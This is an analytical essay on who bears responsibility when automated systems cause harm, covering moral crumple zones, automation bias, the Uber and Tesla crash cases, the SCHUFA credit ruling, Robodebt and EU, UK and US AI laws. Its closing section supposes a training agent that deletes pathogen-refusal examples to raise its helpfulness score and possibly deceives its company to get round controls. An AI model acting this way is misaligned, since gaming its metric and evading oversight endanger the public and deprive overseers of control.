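*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an accident tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had limited control. The operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

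During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that should have kept the reactor cool. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room didn't directly display the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. Many reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft.

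The operators and pilots made serious mistakes, so Elish's point is about how much blame they should bear. Operators are also not always blamed. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The accidents became public only after months of investigation, and the machine's operators could not have seen the fault.

The delivery company's engineer would be an obvious crumple zone because their name is on the approval. Spatola (2026) warns in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that a reviewer may be formally responsible while productivity targets make real scrutiny unlikely. Elish's concept is a reason to consider the head of operations and the developers as well as the engineer, but it does not settle how much blame each deserves.

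In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish two forms of automation bias, which offers a way to judge the engineer's responsibility. In the weak form, a person follows a machine without looking at readily accessible evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, the person has looked at the evidence and follows the machine anyway. When much is at stake, the weak form can amount to negligence, because the person should have checked. In the strong form, the person fails to use their own judgement, which is the reason for having a person there.

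Evidence counts as accessible only if someone with the right training could recognise the conflict with reasonable effort. If the workload or the system's design makes that infeasible, there is no automation bias. On the facts given, the engineer could not have read the log in ten minutes, so Jovchevski and colleagues' distinction does not support a charge of negligence.

Strong automation bias is harder to condemn than it seems. In an experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, pathologists replaced their own estimate with an AI system's in 67 of 560 cases, which made the result worse in 38 and better in 29. Nobody could have told from the decision to defer alone whether it would help. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a reliable machine can be rational, but they argue that its general reliability is not enough to justify deferring when a person has seen specific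 evidence that it is wrong this time.

### Facts that would change the verdict

Small changes to the delivery robot's story move the responsibility from one person to another:

| Changed fact | Effect |
|---|---|
| The summary showed the fall from 36 to 10, but the engineer did not read that line | This is weak automation bias, and the engineer was probably negligent |
| The engineer saw the fall but trusted the agent because its last 200 updates had been fine | This is strong automation bias, and the engineer failed to use their own judgement |
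| The developers had warned the head of operations about the discarded images, and the head of operations knew they would have to answer for any harm | One person now meets the tracing condition, and Matthias's argument no longer excuses them |
| The robots went on learning in the street after the approval | Matthias's argument becomes stronger for the engineer, and attention shifts to whoever chose that design |
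| The company tested every category carefully, and no reasonable test would have revealed the fault | Nobody deserves blame, but by Kiener's account those who contributed still owe the injured man an answer |
| A second engineer would have approved the update if the first had refused | The first engineer is still answerable, but the second is not, because they caused nothing |

The third change is the most damaging for the head of operations, who would have known about the risk and had the power to reduce it. Even without the warning, the head of operations decided how much the engineer could find out before approving an update. The company could have avoided much of the problem by listing in the summary every category whose score had fallen and letting the engineer delay a release without penalty.

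## Court cases and laws on automated decisions

Courts decide narrow questions about automated systems, such as whether a driver committed a crime, whether a car was defective or whether a company broke data protection law. They rarely decide who deserves blame for a machine's mistake in the broader sense that philosophers discuss. The outcome of a case depends on who brings it, what they can claim and what evidence they can obtain. In four well-known cases, responsibility fell on a test driver, a carmaker, a credit agency and a government.

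### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving. Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's safety driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents but does not assign legal blame, reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

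| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The software detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 | The software determined that a collision was imminent and left the response to Vasquez |
| About 1 | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph |

The software later classified Herzberg as an unknown object and a cyclist, but never as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", according to Fortune (2019). Uber's system would not brake hard if doing so could soften a crash but not prevent it. Braking at 7 m/s² for the last second would have cut the car's speed by about 16 mph.

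The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television show, and the NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and weak supervision. The company had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and it rarely checked how the drivers behaved, though it had the means to do so.

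Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so Sheila Polk, the attorney of a neighbouring county, took over the decision on charges, as Polk (2019) explains in a letter. She found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, and the law firm Jones Day (2019) notes that her office did not explain why. In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

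At the hearing, the prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that Uber had made a crash inevitable by putting her in the car without a second employee. The defence also said she had been looking at a work messaging program while the television show played on another phone. Because of the plea, no jury decided between these accounts. No civil court ruled on Uber's share of the responsibility, because it had settled with Herzberg's family.

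*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in an Arizona law journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect a backup driver to respond instantly. The question is fair for backup drivers in general, but Vasquez had more than four seconds in which watching the road would have helped. A better argument in her favour is that people's attention predictably fades when they watch a machine that usually works, and that Uber did little about it. She is only a partial example of Elish's moral crumple zone, because she had the means to prevent the death.

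### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with the plaintiffs. In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible (Insurance Journal, 2026).

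Autopilot needs an attentive driver, and Tesla's instructions warned against using it on roads with stop signs or crossing traffic. The software still let McGee use it on such a road. If he ignored its warnings to pay attention, it locked him out, but only until he put the car into park and back into drive. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that this happened 23 times in the three months he owned the car, including once on the drive that ended in the crash.

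Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a jury could reasonably find two design defects in Autopilot. Drivers could use it on roads it was not designed for, and it arguably did too little to make sure they were paying attention. Jurors do not publish their reasons, so her opinion is the best available guide to why they reached their verdict.

The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla owes its 33% share of that, $42.6 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

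Tesla's main argument is that McGee alone caused the crash. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) pointed out that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and argued that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs had named three missing features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, replies that none of these was standard in 2019 and that the extra braking could have made cars stop for nonexistent hazards.

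These objections are strongest against the demand for better braking. They are weaker against the other criticisms because Tesla had already identified unsuitable roads in its instructions and could have lengthened the lockout without new technology. One of the plaintiffs' experts said a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this speculation, and it is hard to know what McGee would have done without Autopilot.

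In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the losses. That limit would reduce the total from about $243 million to about $170 million.

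Electrek also reports that Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. Tesla had told the victims' side that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher retrieved them. People who sue over an automated system often depend on the manufacturer for evidence, and few can count on finding a researcher who can recover it.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

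Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. If the exception is based on a contract or the person's agreement, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

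In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether a credit score falls under this article. A bank had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The agency gave only a general outline because it considered the details a trade secret, and said that its customers made the decisions.

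The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's two main reasons. First, a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", so the score largely determined the outcome. Second, counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would risk circumventing Article 22, because the bank usually could not explain the score, and the agency that could would have no duty under the article.

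The ruling did not ban credit scores, but left the German court to decide whether national law authorised them with adequate safeguards. It also set no threshold for how much reliance on a score is too much. A bank that refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores clearly draws strongly on the score, but this is less obvious if it refuses 600 after looking closely at their income and savings.

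A human signature at the customer's end may not protect the company that supplied the model. The court looked at how people used the score in practice, much as the EDPS recommends. In a 2025 case about another credit agency, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the same court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated decision.

### The Robodebt inquiry

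Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic and no AI. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared what welfare recipients had reported earning each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the figures did not match and the recipient supplied no other evidence, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earn nothing and receive benefits for the other half. The system would average their annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight, treat them as having earned A$13,000 while on benefits, and demand money back even though they had reported everything correctly.

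In *Amato v Commonwealth* (2019), the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no legal basis for a debt calculated from average earnings. Entitlement depended on what someone earned in each fortnight, which an average does not show. In 2021 the same court approved a settlement that included A$112 million in compensation. The judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

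The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, examined who was responsible and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that income averaging was inconsistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not make this clear. The commission criticised several ministers and senior officials by name. It had no power to convict anyone, so it referred some people to other authorities in a sealed chapter.

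In 2024 Australia's Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Responsibility could be traced because ministers and officials had left written records of advice, proposals and warnings. Even so, the commission's report came eight years after the scheme began, and in the meantime the people who received the letters had to prove their innocence.

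### What a few prominent cases cannot show

These cases involve different legal questions, so they are not evidence that courts generally favour drivers, companies or victims. A prosecutor must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while someone suing for damages usually needs only to show that their account is more likely than not to be true. Cases may therefore end differently because of the standard of proof rather than the technology.

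Cases that reach a verdict are also unusual. Tesla had resolved many earlier lawsuits over its self-driving features or had them dismissed before trial. Marquette University Law School mentions one lawsuit over a fatal crash that Tesla settled just before trial, and another that Tesla won after the jury heard that the driver had been drinking. Suppose a company faces 25 claims, settles the 20 strongest, and wins four of the other five in court. It would have won 80% of its trials but paid on 84% of the claims.

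Settlements are often secret, so outsiders cannot correct for this selection. A verdict is also weak evidence of deterrence, because the company might have changed its product anyway. None of the four cases involved an agent that chose training data or approved a new model, so they can be applied to automated training only by analogy.

### Making a person supervise

One legal approach is to require human oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand, override and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For stand-alone systems, these duties now apply only from December 2027. GDPR Article 22, which already applies, instead gives a right to the person affected by the decision.

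The main objection is that a supervisor may be unable to do what the law expects. The EDPS gives several examples. In one study, 27 radiologists reading mammograms were significantly less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience. When England's exams regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Supervisors may also hesitate to overrule a system for fear of the consequences if it turns out to be right.

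Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, add that the Act badly divides responsibility for addressing automation bias between providers and deployers. The provider must enable supervisors to remain aware of the bias, but it arises in the deployer's workplace, where staffing and time pressure affect it. It is also difficult to prove that a supervisor relied too much on a machine if nobody knows what the right decision would have been.

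Supporters of oversight can reply that Article 26 of the Act requires supervisors to have competence and authority, so a signature alone is not enough. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that harmonised standards should refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable. An authority could then ask a hospital how many planted errors its nurses caught, which is much easier to establish than what one nurse was thinking. This reply is convincing only if the standards require such tests.

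Another weakness of Article 22 is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company may be tempted to avoid the article by adding a reviewer who approves everything. The SCHUFA ruling makes this harder. In 2025 the Commission proposed changes to Article 22 that the digital rights group EDRi thought would weaken it. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a later draft compromise among national governments dropped those changes.

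### Moving responsibility to a company

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how an authorised self-driving vehicle drives. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The Act's safety principles must be designed to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

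The person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for offences such as dangerous driving while the feature is on. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance, and must take over if the car signals them to with enough warning. When a vehicle travels without anyone in charge, a licensed operator has duties too. Under a separate law from 2018, the insurer compensates victims first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

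The Act would not have protected Vasquez, because a test car that needs constant watching is not self-driving in the Act's sense. It would not have protected McGee either, because Autopilot required his attention. Responsibility moves to the company only once the technology is good enough for the driver to stop watching, so this protection does not cover most of today's assisted driving. The Act does restrict marketing that could mislead people into thinking that cars with assisted driving can drive themselves.

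Besides imposing fines, the authorities can suspend or withdraw an authorisation, which would stop the feature from operating across a whole fleet. Critics can object to relying on fines because a large company may treat them as a cost of doing business while no one inside it feels personally responsible. The Act also provides for companies to nominate an individual who is responsible for the safety information they supply and can be prosecuted if it is false or incomplete. That individual is not responsible for every choice the company's engineers make.

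In 2025 the British government planned to put the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how it works after a serious crash. Its advantage over human supervision is that the company, unlike a driver, controls the design, testing and updates.

### Compensation without proof of fault

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. To get compensation, a victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that come onto the market or into service after that date.

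Suppose the delivery robot that broke a man's wrist entered service in Germany in 2027. The directive treats the delivery company as the manufacturer even if the company built the robots for its own use. The man would argue that people are entitled to expect a pavement robot to stop for someone crouching. A court could order the company to disclose the log showing that correct detections of crouching people fell from 36 to 10, and would presume a defect if the company refused. The company could not defend itself by saying that the robot was safe when it entered service, because the company's own update caused the fault.

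The directive is also more generous to victims than Florida law when several people contributed to an injury. Tesla had to pay only 33% of the compensation, while a manufacturer under the directive owes the victim the full amount even if a third party was partly to blame. The manufacturer may then try to recover some of the money from that third party. But the directive provides only for compensation, not for punitive damages like Tesla's $200 million.

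Businesses object that strict liability, under which even a careful manufacturer may have to pay, discourages useful products. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes a similar complaint about the Tesla verdict, which it calls an "innovation tax". The reply is that a manufacturer can spread the cost over all its customers, while an injured person has no way to do so. If 100,000 robots cause two injuries a year and each injury costs €500,000, the manufacturer needs €10 per robot a year to cover them. A manufacturer can also usually avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge.

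The more important limitation is that the directive covers only certain kinds of harm, namely death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover a refused loan, discrimination or an unlawful demand for money, so it would have done little for OQ or most victims of Robodebt. The Commission had proposed a separate law to make some fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

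### The provider of a modified model

These laws assume that someone can identify the producer. Under the AI Act, the provider is the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. An agent cannot be a provider because it is neither a person nor a legal body. If a developer's agent retrains the developer's model, the developer is still the provider and cannot pass its duties to the agent.

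Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training computation. If the company cannot find out how much computation the original took, the cutoff is a third of the threshold for that type of model. That is about 3.3 × 10²² operations for an ordinary general-purpose model (a third of 10²³) and about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for a model that the Act presumes to pose systemic risks (a third of 10²⁵).

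As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would have used about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the limit for modifications would be a third of that, 2.1 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning all its weights on a billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1/5,000 of the limit. Even if an agent repeated this every night and every run counted towards the total, the company would take more than 13 years to reach the limit.

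The Commission expects few modifications to cross the threshold currently. A company that does cross it has a provider's duties only for its own modification, such as documenting the new training data. The rule lets companies calculate in advance whether they will cross the threshold, and it keeps a small business from taking on a large developer's obligations when it adapts a model to its own documents.

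The disadvantage is that a short fine-tuning run could remove a model's refusals to help with weapons without making anyone a new provider. The original developer might reasonably say it never made that version. But if a company builds the modified model into a high-risk system, the provider of that system has duties regardless of how much computation the modification used. The gap is therefore widest for general-purpose uses that the Act does not class as high-risk.

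### Frontier developers and decisions by agents

Three US states have laws aimed at the companies that build the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. They must also publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model.

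Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. The framework must address the risk that such a model will evade oversight, and the company must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and companies can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

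New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

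Suppose an agent at a large developer deletes 5,000 training examples in which a model refuses to help make a pathogen, because removing them raises its score for helpfulness. Under SB 53, the company's framework should describe how it tests for dangerous abilities, and its pre-release report should summarise the results. If the tests reveal the problem and the company fixes it, the company would probably not have to report the deletion. If the agent had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the company would have to report the incident. An Illinois auditor might find that the company had not followed its own procedures.

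All three laws place the duties and penalties on the company, whether a person or an agent made the choice, and none makes a named individual answerable for the deletion. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, but it would not have linked a person to a particular training decision. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models comes somewhat closer, because signatories that build models with systemic risks agree to assign responsibility for managing those risks at different levels of the organisation.

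British banking rules provide a stricter precedent. Since 2016, banks have had to make named senior managers responsible for specific areas, and regulators can fine a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. A similar rule for AI developers could require them to name a manager for each training pipeline and record what its agents may change without approval. Because regulators would have to show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps, the manager would have some protection against being blamed for a fault that nobody could have found. The manager would also have a reason to insist on more than ten minutes for a review.
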